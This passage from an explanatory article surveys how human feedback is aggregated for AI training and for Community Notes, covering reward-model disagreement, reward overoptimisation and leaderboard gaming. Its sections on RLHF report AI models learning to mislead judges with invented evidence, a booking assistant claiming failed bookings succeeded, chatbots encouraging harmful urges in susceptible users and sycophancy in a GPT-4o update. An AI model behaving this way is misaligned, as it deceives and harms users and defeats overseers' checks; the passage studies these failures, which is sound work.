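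Average satisfaction is not clearly the better target either. The Borda count gives less weight to extreme preferences, which harms the poorer students in this example. But Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous.

### Keeping the disagreement

One remedy is to have the reward model predict a range of scores for each reply. In one version of Siththaranjan and colleagues' method, a language model reads each reply and estimates the average and spread of its score. Thurstone's formula then turns these estimates into the probability that a judge chooses one reply over another. Another version predicts the probability of each of several possible scores.

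They tested both on a dataset in which some judges had chosen the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one. The model received no information about which instruction the judges had followed. In the first version, the text of the replies explained 89% of the variation in scores when the model was trained only on the helpfulness choices, 77% when it was trained only on the harmlessness choices, and 53% when it was trained on both. The drop correctly indicated that something missing from the data was affecting people's choices.

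The predicted ranges can also make a system more cautious. The cautious score is the 1st percentile of the range, so it penalises replies that some judges would probably hate. The next test used jailbreaks, prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help, and measured how often each reward model scored a harmful reply above a safe one. The table shows the version that predicts probabilities for several scores.

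| Reward model | Choices it learned from | Prefers the harmful reply | Picks the more helpful reply to harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Range, ordinary score | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Range, cautious score | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious score had roughly half the rate of the single-score model trained on the same data, but it picked helpful replies two percentage points less often. Without the cautious score, the new model did worse than the single-score model on both measures. The comparison involves only reward models, so it doesn't show how a chatbot trained with them would behave. Caution is also the wrong response to some disagreements. For example, a cautious score could penalise information about the Pell Grant because most users dislike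 seeing it.

### Separate models and voting rules

A designer who knows which group each judge belongs to can fit a separate model for each group. The system can then tailor its replies, or use a rule to choose one reply for everybody. MaxMin-RLHF, a 2024 method, maximises the score of whichever group does worst. Suppose a third reply, C, gives the first group of users 0.8 units of satisfaction and the second group 8. Under this rule C beats A and B, because each of those gives one group no satisfaction.

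The rule works only if a unit means the same thing for both groups, and comparisons can't establish that. In a Bradley-Terry model, the unit comes from how consistently people choose. At a gap of ten units, a judge reverses the choice about once in 22,000 comparisons. Someone with a mild but perfectly steady preference for short replies would therefore appear to care enormously, while someone with a strong preference who clicks carelessly would appear to care little.

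Other ways of measuring how strongly judges prefer a reply also have problems. Giving every judge the same range from 0 to 1 assumes everyone cares equally about the choice. Asking judges how much they would pay for their preferred reply would give the richest judges the most influence, which is the opposite of what the poorer students need.

A designer can avoid measuring intensity by explicitly choosing a voting rule. Rafailov and colleagues describe research that looks for a "von Neumann winner", a system that wins at least half the time against any alternative. In the table of three replies, the von Neumann winner is A, which beats each of the others 60% of the time, whereas the Borda count picks B. If instead A beat B, B beat C and C beat A by the same margin, the winner would be a system that gives each reply a third of the time.

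A designer could reasonably choose either reply in the table. A majority prefers A to each alternative, but 40% of judges rank it last, and nobody ranks B last. In 2024, Vincent Conitzer and colleagues argued that social choice theory, the study of voting rules, should guide how developers handle diverse feedback. The theory can help a designer compare the consequences of different rules, but the designer still has to decide which matter most. Designers who fit the usual model are choosing the Borda count, and most of them probably do not realise it.

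### Disagreement as information or as noise

Sometimes people may not need a single winner. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a chatbot telling someone when Malaysia became independent. The chatbot could reasonably answer 1957, when the Federation of Malaya gained independence, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

In one study, researchers collected topics from Malaysian online discussions and had three AI models each reply to every prompt. Twenty Malaysians from a range of ethnic and age groups judged the replies, with three people assigned to each prompt. They marked each reply as acceptable or not, rather than choosing the best one, and explained why. At least two of the three judges accepted more than one reply for 85 of the 107 prompts (79%). For a question about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, for instance, all three accepted a reply that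 gave pragmatic advice, and two also accepted one that weighed moral principles against career obligations.

Keeping only the most accepted reply makes opinion look more one-sided than it was. A majority accepted the reply in position A for 79 prompts, the one in B for 80 and the one in C for 73, but A was the most accepted for 57 prompts, B for 36 and C for 14. Part of A's lead may come from how the researchers broke ties, since 44 prompts had a tie for first place.

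The 79% figure reflects how readily participants accepted replies and doesn't show that they agreed about particular ones. They accepted 65% of all replies, and if they had done so at random, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more replies with majority support. Their written explanations are better evidence that they had reasons for accepting several replies.

Chua and colleagues also did not train a reward model, and a real reward model need not discard every reply except the winner. If judges split evenly between the 1957 and 1963 answers, a Bradley-Terry model gives both the same score, and training with a penalty leaves their relative probabilities unchanged. But comparisons don't show whether either answer is acceptable. Asking judges about acceptability separately would show this, and the designer could still train on a single score.

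CleanRM makes the opposite assumption, that each reply has a true label and that disagreement comes from errors. Pan and colleagues designed it for yes-or-no feedback on single replies, such as likes. For each reply, their method estimates the chance of a "no" if the reply is good and the chance of a "yes" if it is bad. Unlike the error rates in the Dawid-Skene model, these error rates depend on the text of the reply and not on who judged it.

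Suppose that for a certain kind of reply, judges reject 20% of the good ones and accept 10% of the bad ones. If 45% of the recorded answers are "yes", the true share of good replies is (0.45 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.20 − 0.10) = 50%. Noisy answers alone generally aren't enough to estimate the error rates, so the method also needs a small set of trusted, or "clean", labels. It adjusts its error-rate estimates until the corrected answers resemble the clean labels for similar replies, then uses those estimates to correct the reward model's training.

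Pan and colleagues kept 5% of the training labels clean in each of three datasets and randomly reversed some of the rest. The table shows R² on clean test data. An R² of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always predicting the average.

| Dataset | No correction | Best rival method | CleanRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | −0.187 | 0.291 | 0.343 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.383 | 0.470 | 0.483 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.652 | 0.771 | 0.803 |

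Estimating a separate error rate for each reply was important. With one rate for the whole dataset, R² on HelpSteer was only 0.100. CleanRM's advantage over rival methods depends on the measure, though, because several had smaller average absolute errors on all three datasets.

They then used the reward models from PKU-SafeRLHF to train two small language models. One of them, Qwen3-8B, was tested on HarmBench, which measures resistance to harmful requests. Its safety score was 0.665 with the uncorrected reward model, 0.749 with the best competing method and 0.794 with CleanRM. Another AI model judged whether the replies were safe.

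These results may not carry over to real human mistakes. The researchers generated the errors with a model that had learned from the clean labels, so the errors depended on the text in a way that another model could learn. People also make mistakes for reasons that the reply's text wouldn't reveal, such as being tired or misreading the question. The original labels in UltraFeedback came from GPT-4, not from people.

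The assumption that every comparison has a true label is hardest to defend in one of the paper's own examples. A user needs support, and one reply offers practical help while the other offers empathy. Pan and colleagues call both replies appropriate but treat the practical one as the true preference and votes for the other as noise. Chua and colleagues would count both as acceptable. If a company's experts supplied the clean labels and favoured practical advice, CleanRM would learn to treat votes for the empathetic reply as mistakes, no matter how many users really preferred it.

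## Training a system to score well with its judges

A reward model can predict judges' choices well on the replies a chatbot already writes and still be a poor guide for training it. Training changes which replies the chatbot writes, and it favours any that the reward model scores higher than the judges would. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

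In an example adapted from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), a chatbot answers a question with one of three replies. The reward model's score depends 60% on how acceptable the reply is and 40% on how flattering it is.

| Reply | How often the chatbot writes it | Acceptability | Flattery | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 49% | 0.9 | 0 | 0.54 |
| Mediocre | 49% | 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 |
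| Flattering | 2% | 0.4 | 1 | 0.64 |

Before training, the score looks like a good measure because its correlation with acceptability is 0.82. The correlation is this high because the flattering reply is rare. Training multiplies each reply's probability by e^(score/*β*), where *β* is again the strength of the penalty. With *β* = 0.1, average acceptability rises from 0.74 to 0.82, mainly because careful replies replace mediocre ones. With *β* = 0.02, the chatbot flatters the user 86% of the time and average acceptability falls to 0.47.

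If the judges would reject the flattering reply, the reward model has mispredicted their judgment, and showing them the reply would expose the mistake. If they would approve of it, the reward model has predicted their judgment correctly, but that judgment is wrong, so asking them again wouldn't help.

### When the reward model mispredicts the judges

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the first failure. Buying enough human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They had it label 100,000 pairs of replies and trained smaller reward models to predict those labels. They then optimised a language model against each small reward model and treated the large model's score as the true score.

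They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-*n*, in which the language model writes *n* replies and the small reward model picks the one it scores highest. If *d* is the square root of the divergence from the starting model, these curves fitted the true score *R*:

- Best-of-*n*: *R* = *d*(*a* − *bd*)
- Reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(*a* − *b* ln *d*)

Here *a* reflects how quickly the true score rises at first, and *b* how quickly the reward model's mistakes offset that rise. With best-of-*n*, the true score peaks at *d* = *a*/(2*b*), and the gain disappears at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, the gain disappears at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. The small reward model's score kept rising, so a developer who watched only that score would have seen steady progress.

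Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* curve using results for up to 1,000 replies per prompt, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better true scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance.

Simple random error would not explain the fall in quality. Suppose the reward model's score is the true score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance. Replies that score 2 points above average would then have true scores that average only 1 point above the mean. Training would produce half the predicted improvement, but further training would never make the replies worse. A fall requires a different kind of error, such as a bonus for flattery that outweighs true quality among the highest-scoring replies.

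The 2022 experiments used GPT-3 models and found no simple rule for how the peak depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their mathematical model, the largest possible gain grows roughly as

√(min(ln *M*, *K*))

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the divergence that the designer allows. Once *K* is well above ln *M*, allowing more divergence gains nothing and risks optimising the reward model's mistakes. Collecting more comparisons raises the limit very slowly. Going from 600 to 300,000 increases √(ln *M*) by only 40%.

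They tested the effect of *M* by training smaller models on the choices of a 70-billion-parameter reward model, which served as the judge. The formula explained 95–99% of the variation in the best true scores. Plain ln *M* fit almost as well (99.0% against 99.2% in one test), so the square root is less certain than the diminishing returns. The pattern also held when random noise reversed about a third of the labels.

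Direct preference optimisation has the same problem. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Rafailov and others that found a similar rise and fall with this method. In their own experiments, Aouad and colleagues only selected or reweighted replies from an existing language model, without training it, and their judge was still a model. Neither their results nor Gao's show how far a company could train on real people's choices before those people began to dislike the replies.

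### When the judges approve wrong answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied the second failure with human judges. In one task, a language model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Judges had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, a model wrote a short program, and judges had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run it and write their own tests.

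The judges were 35 experienced readers and 10 students who could program in Python. For each task, they evaluated answers to 250 questions without knowing whether an answer came from a model before or after training. They were paid more for correct decisions. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained one model on general preferences from Chatbot Arena and another on people's judgments of similar arguments. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem.

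| Task and source of the reward | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers that judges accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, judgments of arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong. Judges approved 6 to 14 percentage points more answers after training, but the share of correct answers barely changed. On the reading task, guessing would have given judges an error rate of 50%, so an error rate of 58.5% means that the arguments hurt their accuracy more than they helped it.

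The untrained model often contradicted itself or cited irrelevant evidence, which made its mistakes easy to spot. The trained model argued consistently and invented more convincing evidence, such as statistics. Its programs were harder to read and often passed every test the judges thought of. Judges worked just as hard on the trained model's output, using the full three minutes on the reading task in both conditions and spending slightly longer on its programs than on the untrained model's.

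The experiment's design partly explains the programming result. Wen and colleagues chose the two easy tests after seeing that judges wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the training rewarded programs for passing the kind of test that judges use. This is still a fair imitation of training on human approval, because the reward correlated with judges' decisions (0.59) almost as strongly as judges' decisions correlated with one another (0.63). In another test, models trained on actual correctness improved at the tasks and misled judges much less when they were wrong.

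The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), which few people could read properly in the three minutes allowed. Judges with more time would probably catch more errors. The models were also small by current standards, with 7 billion parameters, and a more capable model could make its errors harder to catch. The experiment doesn't show which effect would be larger.

### Training on users' approval

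Companies can also train on feedback from their own users, such as clicks on a thumbs-up button. This feedback costs nothing to collect, but users may lack the information to judge the reply. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, simulated a booking assistant whose attempts to buy a ticket always failed. Users could not see the failure and tended to react badly when told about it, so the assistant learned to say that the booking had succeeded.

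In another simulation, people told the chatbot about a harmful urge, such as a wish to take drugs. Most gave good ratings to sensible advice, but 2% gave them to encouragement. After a few rounds of training, the chatbot encouraged the 2% and advised everyone else normally. It told the groups apart using background details about each user, even when those details did not describe anyone as gullible.

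A paid judge is harder to target in this way because the chatbot usually has no information about who will rate its reply. User feedback comes from the person in the conversation, who may have revealed a great deal about themselves. Standard tests would probably also miss the problem. The chatbot trained with users of whom 2% were susceptible scored about the same as the original on benchmarks for toxicity and for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter people or agree too readily.

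All the users were AI models, and the researchers decided which of them would reward harmful advice. The experiment therefore shows that a system can learn through training to identify susceptible users, but it doesn't show how many real users are susceptible or how they would vote.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began restoring the previous version on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

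The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says these ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that they can favour agreeable replies. It believes this signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The other changes involved memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial when tested alone. The ratings therefore probably contributed, but OpenAI's account doesn't establish how much.

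Before the launch, the update did well in OpenAI's automated tests and in an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy, and no test in the launch process measured it. OpenAI chose the users' approval over the testers' doubts and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

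The A/B test was a weak check on this update. It measured thumbs ratings, preferences between replies and patterns of use, so a model that had learned to win users' approval was likely to do well whether or not its advice was good. The testers' impressions were vaguer, but the testers were comparing the model's behaviour with what OpenAI intended.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an earlier and shorter account, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. The two can differ, as when someone enjoys being told to quit their job but regrets quitting a month later. But a rating is harder to collect after a month, and harder to trace to one reply. OpenAI also said it would test for sycophancy before launches and let concerns about behaviour block a release even when A/B tests look good.

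### Submitting many models and publishing one

A company can also exploit a measure without any training, by entering many models and publishing the one that scores best. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that Meta had tested 27 private models on Chatbot Arena before it released Llama 4. According to the paper's conference abstract, Meta then made one model public, which ranked second. Some of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

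The highest of many scores is too high partly because of luck. Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names and got scores of 1069 and 1052, each with a margin of error of about 20 points. If those are 95% margins, the random error has a standard deviation of about 10 points, and the luckiest of 27 identical models would score about 20 points too high. Collecting more votes reduces this error.

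Arena replied that its scores had not differed by more than chance would explain, and that new votes soon remove the effect of luck. It estimated the remaining advantage at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. It also objected that the researchers had chosen how widely the models' scores varied in a simulation where private testing raised scores much more. The objection is sound, and the paper gives inconsistent results for the simulation, with about 100 points from 10 models in one place and 50 points from 20 models in another.

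New votes don't remove the effect of choosing a model that suits the voters. Singh and colleagues also entered two versions of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059, and nine other models ranked between them. Some of that gap may be a real difference in how much voters liked them. Arena says that any substantial gain must come from a better model and that helping companies find their best model is good. That is true only if voters prefer the better model. In Wen's experiment, training on votes from the same site made wrong answers more convincing without making the model more accurate.

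There is some evidence that companies tailor models to voters. The site's operators said, in a statement reproduced by the blogger Simon Willison (2025), that Meta should have made it clearer that its experimental Llama 4 entry was customised for human preference. Willison also objects that unpublished scores give companies a reason to game the leaderboard and hide useful evidence about how well they build models.

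When Singh and colleagues raised the site's data from 0% to 70% of a model's training examples, its win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. Arena replied that Arena-Hard has only 500 prompts and uses an AI judge, so the result doesn't show how the model would do with human voters.

Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets companies test several private versions of a model, and Arena sends the results only to the company. If the company releases one, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough people have voted on it since the release. The new votes correct a score that was high by luck, but companies can still choose the version that voters like best.

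### Remedies for a mistaken reward model

The most direct way to fix a reward model that mispredicts judges is to show the judges new replies from the trained system and refit the reward model to their answers. If a chatbot has started to flatter judges who dislike flattery, their answers will lower its score. In experiments by Aouad and colleagues, more comparisons raised the best achievable score, even though all of them used replies from the starting model. The researchers leave open how much more it would help to choose new comparisons during training.

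New judgments from the same judges make the second failure worse. Williams and colleagues collected new feedback after every round, and the chatbot's harmful behaviour became more extreme with each one. Each round added more evidence about what susceptible users would approve.

In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the usual penalty for departing from the starting model worked no better than stopping training early, though they warned that this could depend on the settings. Aouad and colleagues' formula indicates that the allowed divergence should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The formula doesn't give designers an exact limit, because the limit also depends on how relevant comparisons for one prompt are to another.

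The penalty also does little to protect a small group of users, because it usually limits the average divergence across all conversations. Suppose a chatbot changes drastically for 2% of users, with a divergence of 5, and not at all for anyone else. The average divergence is then only 0.1, compared with about 6 for Gao and colleagues' best-of-1,000 method.

Another option is to train several reward models and average their scores. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, explains that this makes the system less sensitive to any one model's mistakes. Neither averaging nor adding judges corrects a shared bias, such as a preference for long replies.

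*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains a system against a set of plausible rewards, all of which correlate well enough with the true one. This protects against a wider range of mistakes than relying on one reward does. But the set is still defined by its correlation with a true reward that nobody can observe, and if judges reliably approve convincing errors, their answers will not show how their approval differs from that reward.

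### Helping judges find errors

One way to help judges who approve bad work is to give them a critic, a person or an AI model that points out possible flaws. For the reading task in Wen's experiment, a critic could flag a statistic as missing from the passage. The judge would then need to check only that claim in three minutes, instead of reading the whole passage.

In 2025, human testers of GPT-4o noticed a problem that did not show up in OpenAI's measurements. Their warning had no effect because the company had no rule requiring it to act on a vague concern when the numbers looked good. A more specific criticism, with examples of the model endorsing bad decisions, would have been easier to check and harder to overrule.

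Training can also exploit what AI critics fail to detect. Williams and colleagues used a second AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The booking assistant stopped lying about failed bookings but learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The second model was less reliable at identifying this as harmful. Adding ordinary safety training data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the data, but it improved the chatbot's scores on safety benchmarks.

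The other approach is to split the work into parts that a judge can check. For a program, one judge could check how it handles an empty list and another how it handles very large numbers. HealthBench's rubrics do something similar for medical replies, though physicians often disagreed about whether a reply met a criterion. Splitting also works badly when every part is correct but the conclusion doesn't follow from them. Some of the most misleading arguments in Wen's experiment had this kind of flaw, with plausible steps but a subtle mistake about cause and effect.

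Both approaches address the second failure, but there is little evidence that they work on convincing errors. Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that most studies of critics, debates between AI models and task splitting had not tested these methods on subtle, misleading errors. A critic that catches careless mistakes might miss the ones that survive training because judges overlook them. To find out, researchers could repeat Wen's experiment and give a random half of the judges a critic, then compare how many wrong answers each half accepts.

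## Rules that require agreement across divided groups

On political questions, counting votes favours whichever side has more voters. If 70 of the 100 people who rate a correction support the politician it corrects, they can vote it down even if it is accurate. Weighting raters by how often they agree with the others can give the larger side even more influence. Bridging-based ranking instead favours items approved by people who usually disagree with one another.

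The best-known example is Community Notes on X, formerly Twitter. Volunteers write short notes that correct or add context to posts, other volunteers rate the notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and an algorithm decides which notes everyone sees. The system launched as Birdwatch in January 2021. At first it recommended notes if at least 84% of their ratings were "helpful", which left it open to coordinated abuse (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022, *Birdwatch*). The bridging algorithm replaced that rule in March 2022 (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026, *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*).

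### How the algorithm scores a note

The algorithm counts a "helpful" rating as 1 and a "not helpful" rating as 0, and predicts each rating as

*μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

Here *μ* is the overall mean, *i*ᵤ is how generous the rater is, and *i*ₙ is how helpful the note is to people in general. The last term, the rater's viewpoint multiplied by the note's viewpoint, raises the prediction when the two have the same sign and lowers it when they have opposite signs. The algorithm estimates all these numbers from the ratings, without being given anyone's politics, so people who tend to rate notes alike get similar viewpoints. Only *i*ₙ determines whether a note appears.

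Suppose left-leaning raters have a viewpoint of −1 and right-leaning raters +1, and the mean and rater terms add up to 0.35 for everyone.

| | Left-leaning raters who approve | Right-leaning raters who approve | All who approve | Note term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 95 of 100 | 3 of 20 | 98 of 120 (82%) | 0.20 |
| Note B | 42 of 50 | 38 of 50 | 80 of 100 (80%) | 0.45 |

For note A, the model must predict 0.95 for the left and 0.15 for the right. A note term of 0.20 and a note viewpoint of −0.40 give those values (0.35 + 0.20 ± 0.40). Note B's viewpoint is close to zero, so the note term accounts for its approval. In the 2022 version, a note appears if its term is at least 0.40, so readers see note B and not note A, even though A has more approving ratings and a higher approval rate.

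Often only one side has rated a note, so the ratings can't show whether it is helpful or just partisan. The algorithm therefore penalises large values when it fits the model. The penalty is 0.15 times the square of each mean, rater or note term, but only 0.03 times the square of each viewpoint. If only right-leaning raters have seen a note and their approval leaves 0.6 to explain, the smallest penalty comes from a viewpoint of 0.5 and a note term of 0.1. If both sides approve equally, the note term has to supply the whole 0.6, because a viewpoint that raises the prediction for one side lowers it for the other.

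### Thresholds and safeguards

In the 2022 version, notes with a term of −0.08 or less counted as "not helpful". Those between −0.08 and 0.40 stayed at "needs more ratings", which keeps them off the post. A note that has reached 0.40 stays on the post until its term falls below 0.39, so small changes don't make it repeatedly appear and disappear.

X has since added other checks. According to X's documentation from March 2025, every note that qualifies waits at least 30 minutes for more ratings. A second model predicts which notes will later lose their "helpful" status, partly from whether ratings arrive in bursts, and can extend the wait to 180 minutes. X also rejects a note that both sides dislike, which means that at least three people on each side rated it, each side's average rating is 0.4 or less, and the combined average is 0.3 or less. If surprisingly many raters tag a note as incorrect,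 it must meet a higher standard or can't appear at all.

X also filters raters. Its *Contributor Scores* sets a minimum of ten ratings before a new rater's answers may count. In the 2022 version, the algorithm ran once, dropped raters whose early ratings matched the provisional results less than 66% of the time, and then ran again. This test and a similar one for people who wrote notes removed about half of the raters. The filtering keeps out careless and hostile raters, but it can also exclude people who honestly reject what both sides usually accept.

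Outsiders can check most of this because X publishes the code and the ratings. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) reran the algorithm and got the same status that X did for 99.8% of notes.

### Effects on readers and on sharing

Twitter tested the bridging algorithm by showing people misleading posts with or without a note. In a December 2021 survey, notes chosen by the old 84% rule made people 22% less likely to agree with the post, and notes chosen by bridging made them 41% less likely. Republicans rated the bridging notes about 10 percentage points more helpful than the notes from simpler rules, and Democrats rated them about 3 points more helpful.

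The 41% is probably too high, because Wojcik and colleagues used the same survey to choose the algorithm. In an April 2022 survey using new notes, the reduction was 26%, with no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans. The April survey included no notes selected by the old rule, so the size of bridging's advantage is uncertain. The result also depended on the question asked. Notes made people less likely to agree with a post's main claim but had no significant effect on whether they called the post accurate, perhaps because some people call a post accurate if it fits a larger truth they believe in.

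*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), written by people who work on the system, summarises outside research on Community Notes. One study judged 97% of the notes it examined about COVID-19 vaccines to be entirely accurate. Another found 46% fewer reposts after a note appeared, and a third estimated that notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 62% on average and roughly doubled the odds that the author deleted the post. Such estimates of a note's effect depend on how well researchers can guess what would have happened to the post without it. But Twitter also ran experiments that randomly assigned who saw notes, and people who saw them reshared the posts less.

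A note can sharply reduce later sharing but still come too late for most readers. Engadget's *Elon Musk says X will DM you about posts* (2026) quotes a study in *Nature Communications* of 237,180 posts with notes and their reposts, which found that notes often appear only after a post's early, most viral stage. In July 2026, Musk said that X would start messaging people who had interacted with a post that later received a note. The waiting periods lengthen the delay slightly, but they also keep readers from seeing some notes that would soon disappear.

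### Notes that never appear

Most notes never reach the public. Poynter (2024) reported that fewer than 6% of the roughly 15,000 notes in the three days before the 2024 US election reached "helpful" status. *The Trust-Consensus Paradox*, by the disinformation research group ISD, sampled widely shared false claims about two hurricanes in 2024 and found that only 10% got a visible note, after an average of 46 hours.

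Some notes aren't shown because too few people rate them. Miller and colleagues report that in practice a note needs about ten ratings to be shown, and 54% of undecided notes have fewer. But disagreement or indifference must explain many of the other undecided notes. Among notes by human writers that had at least ten ratings or had already received a verdict, 10.4% were "helpful" and 9.0% were "not helpful", which leaves about 81% undecided.

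These figures are not error rates, because several people may write notes on the same post, and some notes give opinions or dispute posts that need no correction. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence from simulations in which the researchers knew which notes were helpful. The algorithm suppressed a substantial fraction of the helpful notes, although the size of that fraction depends on how realistic the simulated raters were.

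### True claims that divide people

A bridging rule measures whether both sides find a note helpful, not whether it is true. If a note correctly says who won an election but the losing side's supporters reject it, the model attributes the winning side's approval to viewpoint, and the note stays hidden. In *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026) analysed 1.9 million notes and compared the algorithm's estimates of raters' viewpoints with measures of ideology in 13 countries. They conclude that the algorithm captures political divisions well but does too little about the most polarising content. Better estimates of raters' viewpoints would not fix this, because the rule would still require agreement.

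Wojcik and colleagues made this trade-off deliberately. They preferred missing good notes to showing bad ones, which could damage the community and Twitter's reputation. ISD adds that people might trust the system less if notes appeared more often on controversial subjects. These are good reasons to be cautious about a correction that appears under someone's post with the apparent backing of both sides, but weaker reasons to rely on such notes alone, because the false claims that most need correcting during an election are often divisive.

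### One dimension of opinion

The algorithm gives each rater a single viewpoint number, but people who agree about taxes may disagree about vaccines. Suppose vaccine sceptics on the left and the right both approve a misleading note, and few other people rate it. If the number reflects only left-right position, the algorithm would count their approval as agreement across the divide and could show the note.

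In 2022, Wojcik and colleagues tried adding a second viewpoint number, which reduced prediction error only from 0.076 to 0.073. They kept a single number to avoid overfitting, which means fitting chance patterns in a small dataset, and expected to add more later. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) finds the same reason and expectation in X's current documentation.

That reason is less convincing now, because the 2022 model learned from about 124,000 ratings, while the notes that Bouchaud and Ramaciotti studied had 135 million. More ratings overall don't necessarily help with a new note, though, because the model still has to estimate every viewpoint number for that note from its first few ratings. X also fits separate models for some topics, which could pick up divisions that a general model misses. Even if a second dimension improves average accuracy only slightly, it could matter a great deal for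 the few notes that divide people in an unusual way.

### Organised raters

Requiring support from both sides makes it harder for one side to get a note shown, but easier for one side to block it. Each vote from the side with fewer raters also counts for more. If 84 of 100 left-leaning raters and 16 of 20 right-leaning raters approve a note, its term is 0.47 with the same 0.35 baseline as before, so the note appears. If six more right-leaning raters then mark it unhelpful, approval on the right falls to 62%, the term falls to 0.38 and the note disappears, even though 79% of all raters still approve.

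People have tried to remove notes by organizing votes against them. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace Community Notes, Tow Center speaks to contributors* describes a note that refuted a claim about Jacqueline Kennedy seeking methamphetamine. The note gained "helpful" status about three hours after someone proposed it. The account behind the claim then asked more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note unhelpful, and the note lost its status after about a day. The Tow Center found at least twenty similar requests by this Telegram channel and another. The timing suggests that the campaign worked but doesn't prove it, because notes also lose their status when ordinary ratings come in.

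The rater filters make it hard to recruit newcomers for an attack, since ratings from people with no rating history don't count. They offer less protection against patient attackers, who could rate uncontroversial notes honestly until they qualified and then vote together on the few notes they cared about. The model that looks for bursts of ratings can delay such a note, but its final status still depends on the ordinary score.

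### Notes written by AI

Since September 2025, X has let outside developers run AI systems that write notes, and people still rate the notes. A new AI writer must first submit 50 notes that pass automatic checks, such as having working links. Its daily limit on notes depends on its hit rate, which is the share of its notes rated helpful minus the share rated not helpful. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500.

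Miller and colleagues report that by June 2026, X's own AI writer alone was producing 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those shown. On 42% of posts with a visible note, only AI had proposed one. The daily number of notes shown rose by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026, though other changes over the year may have contributed.

X's writer also used only 22% of all ratings. It saves raters' time by skipping posts that seem unlikely to get a visible note and by deleting its own failing notes, sometimes after only three ratings. But both practices could direct effort away from divisive posts, which already get too few notes.

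The more serious concern is accuracy. X trained one of its writing models on what raters had found helpful, and another model rejects drafts that raters seem unlikely to approve. If raters on both sides sometimes approve a plausible mistake, the writing model can learn to make that kind of mistake, as the models in Wen's experiment did. Miller and colleagues measured how raters received the notes but did not have the facts checked independently, so their results don't show whether this is happening.

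AI does little to resolve disagreement between raters. In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, DiResta (2026) describes building an AI writer that looks for evidence about US election rumours and drafts corrections for her approval. She found that accuracy and neutral wording did not guarantee that a note would appear on X. AI writing also gives X a larger part in a system designed to leave decisions to users. X's own AI writer produces about half of the notes shown, although volunteers can still reject them.

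In February 2026, X was testing a version in which an AI drafts a note and people improve it through ratings and suggestions. Social Media Today's *X Tests Collaborative AI-Powered Community Notes* describes the extra speed as a benefit but warns that X's model, Grok, has given false information about past events. Raters can use suggestions to fix such an error instead of only voting the note down.

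### Meta and Polis

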